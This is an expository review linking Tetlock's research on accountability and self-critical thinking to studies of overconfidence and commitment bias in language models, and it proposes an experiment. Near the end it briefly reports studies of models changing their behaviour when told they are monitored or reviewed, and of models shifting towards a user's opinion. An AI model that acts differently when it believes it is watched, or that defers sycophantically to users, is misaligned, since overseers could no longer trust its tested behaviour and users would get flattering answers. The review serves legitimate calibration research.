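Tetlock and colleagues tested the theory on 325 participants, most of them liberal. The participants gave their opinions on affirmative action quotas, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous. The others expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. The researchers either told them nothing about this person's views or described the person as consistently liberal or consistently conservative.

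Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before rating the policies, and the other half rated the policies first. The accountable participants learned about the conversation before doing either, so those who rated first wrote down their thoughts after committing to a position they knew they would have to defend.

The main measure was integrative complexity, which scores the structure of someone's reasoning from 1 to 7, regardless of its conclusion. The score depends on whether people recognize more than one side of an issue (differentiation) and whether they work out how the sides relate (integration). Someone who writes only that capital punishment is barbaric scores 1. Someone who is torn between the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person scores 3. Someone might score 5 by explaining why victims and criminals see the penalty differently,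 and then supporting it only for especially vicious crimes where guilt is certain. Nobody in the experiment scored 7. Two coders rated the texts, and their scores correlated at 0.87. Where they disagreed, the researchers used the score from the coder who did not know the hypotheses.

The table gives the average complexity of the written thoughts and the average attitude. Both are scored from 1 to 7, and higher attitude scores mean more liberal views.

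| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, stand first | Attitude, thoughts first | Attitude, stand first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

The complexity scores mostly fit the theory. When people wrote their thoughts first, an audience with unknown views raised complexity from 1.56 to 2.05, significantly more than either audience with known views. When people took a stand first, the same audience lowered complexity from 1.64 to 1.39. The demand for justification was the same in both cases, so its effect depended on whether people had already committed themselves. The differences are modest, since a score of 2 is halfway between seeing one side of an issue and recognizing two.

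Tetlock and colleagues also measured one-sidedness, the share of a person's thoughts that favoured whichever side the person mentioned more often. Among people who wrote their thoughts first, this share was 0.82 with no audience and 0.75 with an audience of unknown views. A conservative audience had much the same effect (0.74), which is unexpected given the complexity scores. Among people who took a stand first, only the liberal audience made a significant difference, raising the share from 0.86 to 0.92. This measure adds little independent support because it correlated at −0.80 with complexity.

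Participants shifted their attitudes towards their partner's views only when they wrote down their thoughts first. Their ratings then averaged 5.49 for a liberal partner and 4.37 for a conservative one, against 4.80 with no audience. When they rated their attitudes first, the audience made no significant difference. This was unexpected, because if conformity is an almost automatic way to save effort, people should conform whether or not they have had time to think. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that participants had tried to see the issues from their partner's point of view and had partly adopted it. That is plausible, because the instructions presented the written thoughts as confidential, whereas the partner would see the ratings. But the shifts became smaller without disappearing when the researchers controlled for the number of liberal and conservative thoughts, so some participants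 may have told their partner what they thought the partner wanted to hear.

Taking a stand also didn't simplify people's thinking when they weren't accountable for it. The theory allowed that people might bolster their views even in private, because they dislike feeling inconsistent, but anonymous participants scored 1.64 after taking a stand and 1.56 before. They did write more liberal thoughts after taking a stand (an average of 2.26, up from 1.75), which in a mostly liberal group suggests that they gathered support for their views. But only people who expected to defend their position lost sight of the other side.

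There is little sign here of low-effort fence-sitting, another way to handle an unknown audience. Among people who wrote first, the average attitude moved only from 4.80 to 4.68, on a scale with a midpoint of 4. An average can hide movement from both ends towards the middle, but a person who just ticked the middle box would have no reason to write more complex thoughts in private.

### Accountability and realistic confidence

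Opinions about capital punishment have no correct answer, so the 1989 experiment cannot show whether complex thinking improves judgement. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, used a task with correct answers. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 items of a personality test, predicted how the same people had answered 16 others, and rated their confidence in those predictions. One group expected to remain anonymous. A second group learned before seeing the test answers that they would have to justify their responses, and a third learned this only after seeing them.

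The people who knew in advance formed more complex impressions, made more accurate predictions and reported more appropriate confidence than either of the other groups. Because the benefit depended on early notice, accountability probably changed how people took in the evidence. If people had only wanted to avoid embarrassment, those told late could have lowered their confidence too. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) later reported in *Accountability* that the more complex thinking accounted for the improvements in accuracy and confidence.

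Higher accuracy can itself reduce overconfidence. Someone who states 80% confidence and is right 60% of the time is overconfident by 20 points. If more careful thought raises their accuracy to 70% and their stated confidence stays at 80%, the gap halves. Better calibration under accountability therefore does not always mean that people have become less confident.

In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggested a mechanism that could link self-criticism to confidence. People may become overconfident because they rely more on evidence for their chosen answer than on evidence against it. This could happen while they search their memory for an answer or afterwards, when they review the evidence and decide how sure they are. If so, making people write down the evidence before they choose or evaluate an answer should improve calibration. An audience whose views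 are unknown could have a similar effect, because it gives people a reason to look for evidence on both sides.

Tetlock and colleagues note that accountability reduced overconfidence, whereas earlier research had found that making a judgement more important worsened it. People with more at stake may try harder without looking for objections, and extra effort spent supporting a favourite answer would only make them more confident in it.

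Looking at more evidence can also be harmful. Tetlock and Boettger studied the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details make people's predictions less extreme. They asked students to predict the grades of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants learned only his study hours, while others also learned, for example, that he was cheerful and played tennis or racquetball a few times a month. At least 80% of the people in a pretest had judged each detail useless for the prediction, so by Bayes' rule the details should not have changed it.

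Accountable participants were more affected by the irrelevant details than unaccountable ones. They also responded more to additional useful information, such as whether Robert found his courses interesting. Caution alone does not explain this, because it would have pulled all their predictions towards the middle. Accountability led people to use more information but not to judge better which of it mattered. Each condition had only ten people, though the experiment repeated the test with a second scenario, about a psychotherapy patient.

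Telling people early that they will be held accountable improves their confidence when they would otherwise overlook useful evidence. It can make their judgement worse when the best approach is to rely on one or two good clues and ignore the rest.

### Answering for the process or the outcome

People can be accountable for how they reach a judgement or for how it turns out. Under process accountability, a doctor has to show that the right tests were done and the results weighed properly. Under outcome accountability, the doctor is judged only on whether the diagnosis was correct. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, review experiments that compare the two, most of which favour process accountability. They cite a 1996 study by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates as evidence that process accountability produces better-calibrated probabilities.

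Researchers have suggested two main reasons for this advantage. The first is that people who will be judged on results may feel so much stress that their thinking becomes rigid, while people who only have to follow a defensible procedure can feel safe even if bad luck leads to a poor result. The second is that a demand for accuracy gives people an incentive without telling them how to be accurate, whereas questions about process direct their attention to the method.

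The advantage has limits. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found that people who had to justify their process also considered irrelevant information more often, much like the participants who diluted their predictions of Robert's grades. So process accountability should help most when the extra information people consider is relevant. De Langhe and colleagues found that it improved judgements made by weighing and adding up separate pieces of information, but not those that depend on recalling similar cases.

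Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, found no benefit for accuracy in either kind of task. In their first experiment, 144 people learned to estimate the toxicity of imaginary bugs, from 0 to 50, using features such as leg length. During 250 practice trials, everyone received feedback on the correct answer. On 20 randomly chosen trials, one group had to explain their estimate well enough for another person to reproduce it.

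In a final test without feedback, the typical error was 6.2 for this group and 5.5 for people who had never explained anything. The researchers' statistical analysis favoured, by more than five to one, the conclusion that explaining had made no difference. People used the same strategies whether or not they gave explanations. A second experiment, with 110 people, used a simpler task in which adding up the features works well, and again found no effect.

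Explaining their answers lowered participants' confidence. Participants rated their confidence by estimating how far they were from the correct answer, and they expected larger errors on trials where they had just explained themselves. The increase was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and slightly larger in the second, and it did not extend to the trials before or after. Since accuracy stayed the same, the explanations must have changed how sure people felt, or how sure they were willing to say they were.

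These people explained answers they had already given, so defensive bolstering would have raised their confidence. But they had to make their reasoning reproducible, which is different from defending it against a critic. They may have noticed how vague their reasoning was when they tried to write down a usable rule. The drop in confidence was probably justified. In the final test of the first experiment, people expected to be off by about 3.4 on average, well below their typical error of 5.5 to 6.2, even allowing for the extra weight the error measure gives to large misses.

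### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, so they can't show what happens when people have months to learn. Researchers could study this in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US government's Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people forecast the answers to as many as 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. They could update their probabilities at any time until a question closed.

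The researchers randomly assigned most of these forecasters to be accountable for outcomes, process or both. All three groups first took the same 90-minute training course, which taught them, among other things, to check how often similar events had happened in the past. Outcome-accountable forecasters were scored only on accuracy and could use any method. Process-accountable forecasters were scored on how they worked. Half of their score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from other trained forecasters' ratings of their written explanations. For the hybrid group, accuracy and process counted equally.

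The researchers compared the groups by averaging the forecasts within each group and scoring the averages on 135 questions. Their version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so it runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.5, twice what it scores on the scale used earlier.

| Accountable for | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Outcome | 0.28 |
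| Outcome and process (hybrid) | 0.30 |
| Process | 0.33 |
| Nothing | 0.41 |

The differences between the process group and the other two accountable groups were statistically significant but small. The much larger gap between outcome accountability and no accountability is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not assign people to the no-accountability group at random. Forecasters in that group used a separate platform, came to the tournament through press coverage and faced fewer entry requirements. They also received no training or feedback. Training probably doesn't explain the gap, since outcome-accountable forecasters scored about the same with it (0.28) as without it (0.27), but differences in recruitment or feedback could.

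Individual forecasters in the process and outcome accountability groups were about equally accurate on questions that opened early in the season, but the outcome group did better on later questions. The researchers had predicted this later advantage, but they had also expected process accountability to work better at first. The gap between the group averages also widened over the life of a single question. Hybrid forecasters individually performed about as well as those accountable only for outcomes.

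The process group performed poorly even though it had the strongest incentive to use the recommended methods, and forecasters who reported using those methods were more accurate in all three groups. This may be because good forecasters use the methods when they help, while people who earn points for using them do so even when the methods don't help.

Process accountability made people more persuasive. Forecasters who read others' written explanations changed their own forecast 10.6% of the time when the explanation came from the process group, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. About 85% of these changes made forecasts more accurate, and the average improvement was similar whichever group wrote the explanation. So the explanations helped other people, although having to write them did not make the writers better forecasters. Anyone who judges a forecast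 by the quality of its justification could easily have trusted the process group too much.

### Why the laboratory and the tournament may disagree

Patil and colleagues had already pointed out that laboratory experiments tend to make process accountability look better than it is. Participants who have to justify their process usually don't know what the evaluator considers a good one, while those who answer for outcomes often know the standard their answers will be compared with, such as a statistical model's predictions. In terms of Tetlock's theory, a vague standard works like an audience with unknown views, and people respond by considering many possible objections. Clear guidelines work more like an audience with known views, which people can satisfy by conforming, so process accountability in real organizations can turn into box-ticking.

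The tournament's standards fell between clear and vague. Forecasters knew the guidelines but had to decide how to apply them, and the people who rated their explanations rewarded usefulness as well as compliance. The result is therefore consistent with Patil and colleagues' argument but does not prove it, since the tournament did not compare clear standards with vague ones.

Feedback may be more important. Outcome-accountable forecasters received an accuracy score whenever one of their questions was settled, about three times a month. Process-accountable forecasters learned the outcomes but saw a detailed breakdown of their Brier scores only after the season. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so it also rewarded outcome-accountable forecasters for honest probabilities, whereas the process score did not depend on the probability. The two groups started level and gradually moved apart,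 as one would expect if people were learning from their accuracy scores. An hour-long experiment would miss this. Because the tournament tested outcome accountability together with better feedback, the benefit may have come mostly from the feedback.

The tone of the demand could also matter. In many experiments on process accountability, researchers invited participants to an interview about their reasoning, which suggests respect for their opinion. Participants in outcome conditions often got only a bonus for good results. Patil and colleagues argue that a few words can change how people respond, for example asking them to "help us to understand why you see things as you do" instead of ordering them to justify themselves. In the 1989 experiment, accountable participants felt more nervous than unaccountable ones (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale) but also had more fun (3.93 against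 3.15).

The studies may disagree less than they appear to, because they measured different things. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates' result concerns calibration, while a Brier score also reflects discrimination. Process accountability could therefore improve calibration and still worsen Brier scores. Averaging a group's forecasts also changes how extreme they are, so the group scores are a poor guide to whether any single forecaster was overconfident.

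Outcome accountability is also not always as straightforward as it was in the tournament, where the researchers chose the questions and the scoring rule. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), a chapter written for US intelligence agencies, warns that managers could inflate their accuracy scores by taking on more easy questions or reclassifying errors as "almost right". Some forecasts also change the outcome. If a government prevents an attack because an analyst predicted it, the prediction looks wrong.

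### When accountability helps, and what it changes

Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking only under fairly specific conditions. People have to learn that they will be held accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know the audience's views. They also need to believe that the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, is interested in how they reach their judgement and has a legitimate reason to ask. Lerner and Tetlock later proposed a broader framework for predicting when accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it or increases it (*Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, 2003).

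These conditions are hard to meet. Tetlock told Beck in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. People who see an audience as illegitimate may defend their views more vigorously or stop trying. In politics and business, people also usually know a good deal about what their audience wants, and they often have to defend decisions they can no longer change.

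In an experiment reported in *Do the Right Thing* (1999), staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasize information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. This resembles conformity in Tetlock's theory, but here people conformed in their choice of evidence, which is harder to notice than conformity in a stated opinion.

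Lerner and Tetlock also asked whether accountability changes what people think or only what they say. Tetlock and Mellers approach this question by imagining three analysts who are equally good at telling which countries are secretly developing nuclear weapons. One raises the alarm at the slightest suspicion, another waits for overwhelming evidence, and the third treats missed threats and false alarms as equally bad. Pressure from above can easily turn one kind of analyst into another. But unless the pressure also changes what information analysts gather or how they process it, they will only trade one kind of error for another.

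The same reasoning applies to confidence. A fall in average confidence is weak evidence of better thinking, because an overconfident person who responds to accountability by taking ten points off every stated probability improves their calibration but not their discrimination. If accountability makes them think more carefully, their discrimination may improve too. Accuracy may also rise, as it did for Tetlock and Kim's participants but not for the people who explained their estimates of toxicity.

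Another approach is to remove the audience. Tetlock told Beck about "elastic-band" shifts, in which people move towards an audience's view and return to their own once the audience has gone. Someone who has really changed their mind should give the same answer in private, and the private-grader test that Shapira and colleagues used on language models relies on this reasoning. The test works less well for bolstering, because people who have spent an hour collecting reasons why they were right may still believe them after the audience has left. Their private confidence would then be as inflated as their public confidence.

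## Commitment and self-criticism in language models

People remember the answers they have given, so psychologists cannot easily tell how much of a person's confidence comes from the evidence and how much from having taken a position. This is easier to test in language models, because a model carries over only the text from earlier in a conversation. An experimenter can edit that text to remove the model's answer or attribute it to someone else.

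Such experiments can show whether a model behaves like a person who bolsters a position or like one who looks for its weaknesses in advance, but they reveal much less about why. In Tetlock's theory, people bolster because backing down would make them look weak. A model could do the same simply because speakers in its training text tend to stand by what they have just said. Someone deciding whether to trust a stated confidence of 90% mostly needs to know how the model behaves, but the cause matters for predicting which instructions would change that behaviour.

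### Hiding a model's answer from itself

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 12B two-option questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. After the model answered, a second prompt repeated the exchange and added advice from another language model. This adviser was fictitious, so the researchers could set its answer and accuracy. The prompt showed Gemma's first answer in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. The adviser picked the same option or the other one, or its answer was also blanked out. The prompt also gave the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100% in steps of ten. Gemma then gave a final answer. It answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations of these conditions.

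The researchers measured Gemma's confidence from the token probabilities it gave to the two options, rescaled to fit its accuracy on separate questions. They tracked its confidence in its first choice, even if it later switched, and compared this with the confidence implied by Bayes' rule. The results apply to stated confidence only if it responds to commitment in the same way as token probabilities.

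Gemma's confidence matched the Bayesian value almost exactly when its first answer was hidden and it received no usable advice, so asking twice did not by itself distort its confidence. When its first answer was visible, its confidence was 21 points too high, although it had received no new information, and it never changed its answer.

With the first answer hidden, Gemma changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes after opposing advice, but only 1.10 times as much after supporting advice. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other option. The model's confidence should fall by 17 points, to 63%, and it should keep its answer. If its confidence fell 2.58 times as far, to 37%, it would switch. If the adviser agreed, the model's confidence should rise to 90%, and a rise 1.10 times as large would take it to 91%.

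Gemma's switching points show the same oversensitivity. With its answer hidden, Gemma switched more often than not when its initial confidence was below 77% and the adviser was 50% accurate. The threshold was 92% for an adviser with 60% accuracy and 96% for one with 70%. Bayes' rule would put these thresholds at 50%, 60% and 70%.

Kumaran and colleagues found both biases in two other models whose token probabilities they could read. In the table, a positive error means confidence in the first choice was higher than Bayes' rule implied.

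| Measure | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in confidence when the first answer is visible | 21 points | 20 points | 14 points |
| Reaction to opposing advice (1 = Bayesian) | 2.58 | 3.40 | 2.44 |
| Reaction to supporting advice (1 = Bayesian) | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.08 |
| Error after opposing advice, answer hidden | −30 points | −34 points | −31 points |
| Error after opposing advice, answer visible | +9 points | +1 point | −25 points |

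The same model can therefore keep its answer too readily in one situation and abandon it too readily in another. Seeing its earlier answer raises its confidence and disagreement lowers it, each by more than the evidence warrants, so the result depends on which effect is larger. When GPT-4o could see its first answer and received no usable advice, it changed that answer 0.7% of the time. When an adviser disagreed, it changed its answer 83.8% of the time. A user would therefore be far more likely to get a different answer by quoting a contrary opinion than by merely inviting the model to reconsider. In Gemma 3 27B, the two errors nearly cancelled when an adviser disagreed with a visible answer, so a test of that condition alone would have made the model look well calibrated on average.

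Ordinary chats keep the first answer visible, so both biases should operate there. The effect of disagreement is harder to measure there, because the researchers had to subtract the average boost that the visible answer gives to confidence before estimating the reaction to advice. For Gemma 3 12B, this gave a factor of 2.0. The subtraction assumes that the two effects add together, which is doubtful when confidence is already close to 100%.

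### Why a visible answer raises confidence

The bias does not seem to come from the model simply copying what it sees. The researchers asked which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time but its real answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was still processing the question. The bias also does not seem to arise because text in the conversation outweighs knowledge stored in the model's weights, since it was just as large when the researchers invented the cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt.

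The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Gemma was therefore more reluctant to switch only when it saw its own answer, which is hard to defend as a sensible use of evidence. Another model makes partly different mistakes, so its answer should be more informative than a repeat of Gemma's own. However, the prompt also included a note that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have weakened the answer's influence.

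Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to a drive for self-consistency. In the 2026 journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, they again describe two competing mechanisms and report that both operate in reasoning tasks as well as factual questions. The experiments show that authorship matters, but a drive for self-consistency is only one possible explanation. A model that had learned how conversations usually continue would also treat its own earlier turns differently from a quotation.

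The behaviour also differs from defensive bolstering because Gemma answered with a single letter, so it gathered no reasons for its choice, and nobody asked it to justify itself. In the 1989 human experiment, taking a stand made people's thinking more one-sided only when they expected to defend it. A closer human parallel is choice-supportive bias, in which people come to think better of an option because they chose it. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025) reports that this bias increased in model-based agents when they perceived themselves to be in control. It also reports that the bias depended heavily on the wording of the prompt and may be weaker in larger models.

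### The same answer from the model or the user

Stated confidence shows a similar bias. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. They placed each option either in the model's own reply or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. The average difference was 18 points when they gave a percentage, 27 points when they chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high", and 16 points when confidence was measured by P(True).

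The bias varied widely between models. For percentages, it was 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points in Qwen3 30B. In GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the study, it was 11 points for percentages and 22 for the verbal scale.

As a remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose presenting the model's answer as part of the user's message when asking for confidence. When models gave their confidence as percentages, this lowered the average ECE on MMLU by 18 points. The method needs only a new prompt, with no training or access to the model's internals.

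The MMLU result probably overstates the benefit. The models rated all four options, three of which were always wrong, so the right average confidence was 25%. Their ratings added up to far more than 100%, so anything that lowered them would have reduced the ECE. In normal use, a model rates only the answer it prefers. Qwen3 30B answered 83% of the questions correctly. If it stated 95% for its preferred answers, a cut of 35 points would turn an overstatement of 12 points into an understatement of 23. However, the remedy also helped on questions without listed options. When the models stated confidence as percentages, the average ECE fell by 8 points on school mathematics, 6 points on questions about common misconceptions and 15 points on an open-ended version of MMLU.

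Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues contrast their result with sycophancy, since a sycophantic model should have more confidence in the user's answer. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the user in these prompts supplies an answer without endorsing it. The wording also differs slightly, with "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. A user who wrote "I'm sure it's B" would add social pressure, and in the BASIL experiments models shifted further towards a user's opinion than towards a third party's. The remedy therefore makes most sense in a separate conversation where the user shows no preference.

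### Debating an identical copy

Debates come closer to bolstering, because the models have to give reasons for a side. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models debated six policy motions over three rounds. After each of its speeches, a model privately stated its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two sides' stated chances should average 50%, whoever argues better. A higher average shows overconfidence without a judge having to decide who won.

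| Opponent and instructions | After opening speech | After final speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different model | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Identical copy, described as equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Identical copy, odds stated to be exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Identical copy, stated chances shown to both sides | 63.5% | 74.2% |

When models debated identical copies of themselves, they were already 14 points too confident after one speech and 25 points too confident by the end. Telling them that the odds were exactly even removed their initial overconfidence on average, but their confidence still rose by 7 points. When different models debated, both sides claimed at least a 75% chance of winning in 61.7% of debates.

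A model may have good reason to become more confident during a debate, for example if its opponent argues badly. But the opponent should then become less confident, so average confidence should stay at 50%. Some of the overconfidence could come from the design, because whenever a model stated its chances, it had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's. This doesn't explain the rise in confidence, because the model was always one speech ahead, and a lead of three speeches to two should matter less than a lead of one to none.

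The results fit the idea that producing arguments for a side makes a model more confident in it. They don't isolate that cause, since Prasad and Nguyen included no condition in which a model read the same speeches without having written them. A chance of winning also differs from a chance of being right, because a good debater can win with a false claim. College debaters in a study that Prasad and Nguyen cite were similarly confident, putting their chances of winning at 65% on average, although their estimates varied far more than the models' did.

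The averages differed widely between models. After the opening speech in debates against a copy of itself, Gemini 2.0 Flash put its chance of winning at 43% on average, and a small DeepSeek R1 model put its chance at 77%, with only 12 observations for each model. Making the stated chances public hardly changed them, which is some evidence that the models were not adjusting their confidence with the opponent in mind.

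### Asking for confidence before there is an answer

If an existing answer inflates a model's confidence, asking for its confidence before it answers might help. Kumaran's commitment study suggests that the timing matters. A probe of Gemma 4's activations predicted whether the model would later commit or abstain far better just after it answered (AUROC 0.94) than at the end of the question, before it answered (0.68). Just after the answer, the activations also fell into two distinct groups. The smaller group contained 15.7% of cases, about the same as the share in which the model later abstained (15.3%). So something close to a decision to commit or abstain may already exist by the time anyone asks how sure the model is.

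Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested a method they call answer-free confidence estimation. A model reads ten questions and estimates how many it could answer correctly, and it answers them in a separate prompt. The fairest comparison is a prompt that asks the model to answer the ten questions and then estimate how many it got right. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of both methods, in percentage points, for an easy subject (college biology) and for the average of three expert-level subjects (physics, chemistry and biology).

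| Model | Expert level, estimate after answering | Expert level, estimate without answering | College biology, estimate after answering | College biology, estimate without answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.6 | 16.8 | 5.0 | 17.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 50.2 | 16.1 | 7.9 | 17.1 |
| GPT-4o | 28.1 | 15.7 | 5.0 | 3.6 |

The method greatly reduced overconfidence on hard questions. On college biology, where all three models were right at least 89% of the time, it made calibration worse for Llama and Claude. These two models' confidence also varied little with difficulty, so the method seems mostly to have lowered their confidence on easy and hard questions alike. Only GPT-4o's confidence became noticeably more sensitive to difficulty. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4o's average ECE fell by 58% compared with an ordinary prompt, but their subject-by-subject results give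 43%, because the averages for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet appear to have been swapped.

A user also can't tell from an estimate such as "seven out of ten" which three answers to check. And a model can be very overconfident before it has an answer, as GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was when it forecast which open conjectures it would settle. Answer-free estimation removes a position the model might defend, but it doesn't supply any objections.

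### Looking for faults before stating a number

Asking a model to reason about its confidence may make it more overconfident. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) tried a prompt in which the model answered a question and reasoned about its confidence before giving a score. An initial analysis indicated that this reasoning often justified wrong answers and so reinforced the model's overconfidence. This resembles bolstering more closely than anything in the latitude experiment, since the model was generating reasons for its answer. However, the observation is brief, and the models are now several years old.

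Asking models to look for faults works better. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had agents review finished software changes and estimate the chance that they were correct. One version of the prompt instructed the agents to look for bugs and ways the change could fail before estimating. This reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for a GPT model and from 0.37 to 0.24 for a Claude model. The AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini but stayed at about 0.55 for GPT. So the GPT agent became less overconfident without getting better at distinguishing correct changes from incorrect ones.

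The fault-finding agents also took more steps per task than the ordinary reviewers, 23.4 on average compared with 12.7, and cost more than twice as much. Some of the improvement may therefore come from longer inspection and not from the search for objections. A fair test would give both groups the same number of steps.

Koriat and colleagues' account of human overconfidence implies that more thinking reduces overconfidence only if it brings up evidence against the answer, which would explain why the two kinds of prompt have different effects. No published study appears to have run the simplest test of this on factual questions. In that test, a model would state a probability after listing either the strongest objections to its answer or, as a control, supporting reasons of equal length.

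### Telling a model that someone will check its reasoning

The closest thing to an accountability experiment is a small study of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave the model arithmetic and calendar problems with exact answers. They ran each version of the prompt 24 times at medium reasoning effort and 24 times at high.

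One comparison varied whether the prompt praised caution, rewarding the model for hedging when unsure, or competence, rewarding confident and concise answers. At high effort the model was right 19 times out of 24 under praise for caution and 16 times under praise for competence, a difference that could easily arise by chance. At medium effort it was right 15 times under both. Confident errors numbered 4 under praise for caution and 8 under praise for competence. This is consistent with the praise changing how the model presented its answers, because a hedged answer doesn't count as a confident error even if the model is no better at recognizing its mistakes.

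Ahmed and colleagues also compared two other prompts. One told the model that someone would review its reasoning and asked it to show its steps. The other asked for only the final answer, as briefly as possible. With the review prompt, the model wrote over 1,000 more characters of reasoning and made 2 confident errors instead of 4 at each level of effort. It got one fewer answer right at medium effort and two more right at high effort. The review prompt combined the announcement with the request for steps, so either could have caused the difference. The researchers also counted hedges and confident errors without asking the model for a probability, so we can't tell from their study whether announcing a review improves calibration.

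Larger experiments have confirmed that descriptions of an audience affect style. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates between copies of GPT-5.2 about whether AI is conscious. The agents' vocabulary diversified more when the prompt said humans were actively monitoring them (24% to 25%) than when it described an audience of researchers who would not monitor or evaluate them (17.7%), while the passive audience led to longer messages. The debate question has no agreed answer, and the study did not measure confidence. Xu and colleagues did measure confidence, and found that models stated more of it when asked to adopt the role of an "expert" than that of a "layman", although their accuracy was about the same.

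### From accountable people to language models

If accountability is to affect a model as it affects people, several things have to be true, and the evidence for them is uneven.

**The model represents an audience.** Models write differently for different audiences, and in the private-grader experiment by Shapira and colleagues they registered who would read their reply. But a prompt that mentions evaluation could trigger formal language without the model representing a reader. Changing the reader in that experiment also had little effect on the answers, so a model can apparently represent its audience without adjusting to it.

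**The model infers the audience's views, or detects that it lacks the information to do so.** Models respond readily to opinions that a user states. An audience with unknown views, the condition that made people more self-critical, is a harder case. Training on human ratings may have taught a model what readers generally like, such as confident and agreeable answers. If it treats an unfamiliar reader as a typical rater, it has in effect guessed the reader's views, and it may conform to that guess instead of preparing for objections.

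The explanation that a model's earlier text commits it to a position has the best support, from the latitude experiments and the comparison of answers attributed to the model and to the user. However, an experimenter can remove a model's commitment by deleting a line or changing who it is attributed to, which is impossible with a person. The effect also appears when no one asks the model to justify its answer, so there is no reason to assume that asking for justification would strengthen it, as it does in people.

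The software reviews support the claim that self-criticism affects the confidence a model states. But if stated confidence mainly reflects commitment, a model could write sensible objections and then give the same number it would have given without them. GPT-OSS-20B's longer reasoning does not prove better judgement, because answer length was only weakly related to accuracy.

The analogy could also hold because training text includes many examples of people writing for sceptical readers, such as referee reports and replies to critics. A model might imitate their caution when a prompt describes a similar situation, even if none of the human motives apply. Accountability might then change the tone of an answer more reliably than its calibration, because tone is easier to imitate than knowledge of one's own errors.

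### An experiment to test the analogy

No published experiment appears to have varied both what a model knows about its audience and whether it commits to an answer before or after reasoning. Such an experiment could follow the design of the 1989 experiment, but its questions should have known answers so that researchers can measure calibration. Two-option questions that the model answers correctly 60% to 80% of the time would leave room for accuracy to rise or fall.

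One factor is the reader. The prompt could mention no reader, describe one whose views are unknown and who will question the model about its answer, or describe one who favours a particular option. The researchers would choose that option at random and tell the model that this reader is right half the time on such questions, so any shift towards the reader's opinion would be an error. The other factor is whether the model writes down considerations before or after it answers. In both cases, it finishes by stating the probability that its answer is right.

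If models behave like Tetlock's participants, the results should look roughly like this:

| Reader | Considerations first | Answer first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | baseline | little change |
| Views unknown | more objections, better calibration | fewer objections, higher confidence in wrong answers |
| Favours a random option | answers shift towards that option | answers hold, with more reasons in their favour |

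The latitude experiments suggest a different result in the top row, with higher confidence after an early answer even when there is no reader. The decisive test is therefore whether a reader of unknown views raises confidence in one order and lowers it in the other. If the prompt merely makes the model sound more careful, confidence should fall by a similar amount in both.

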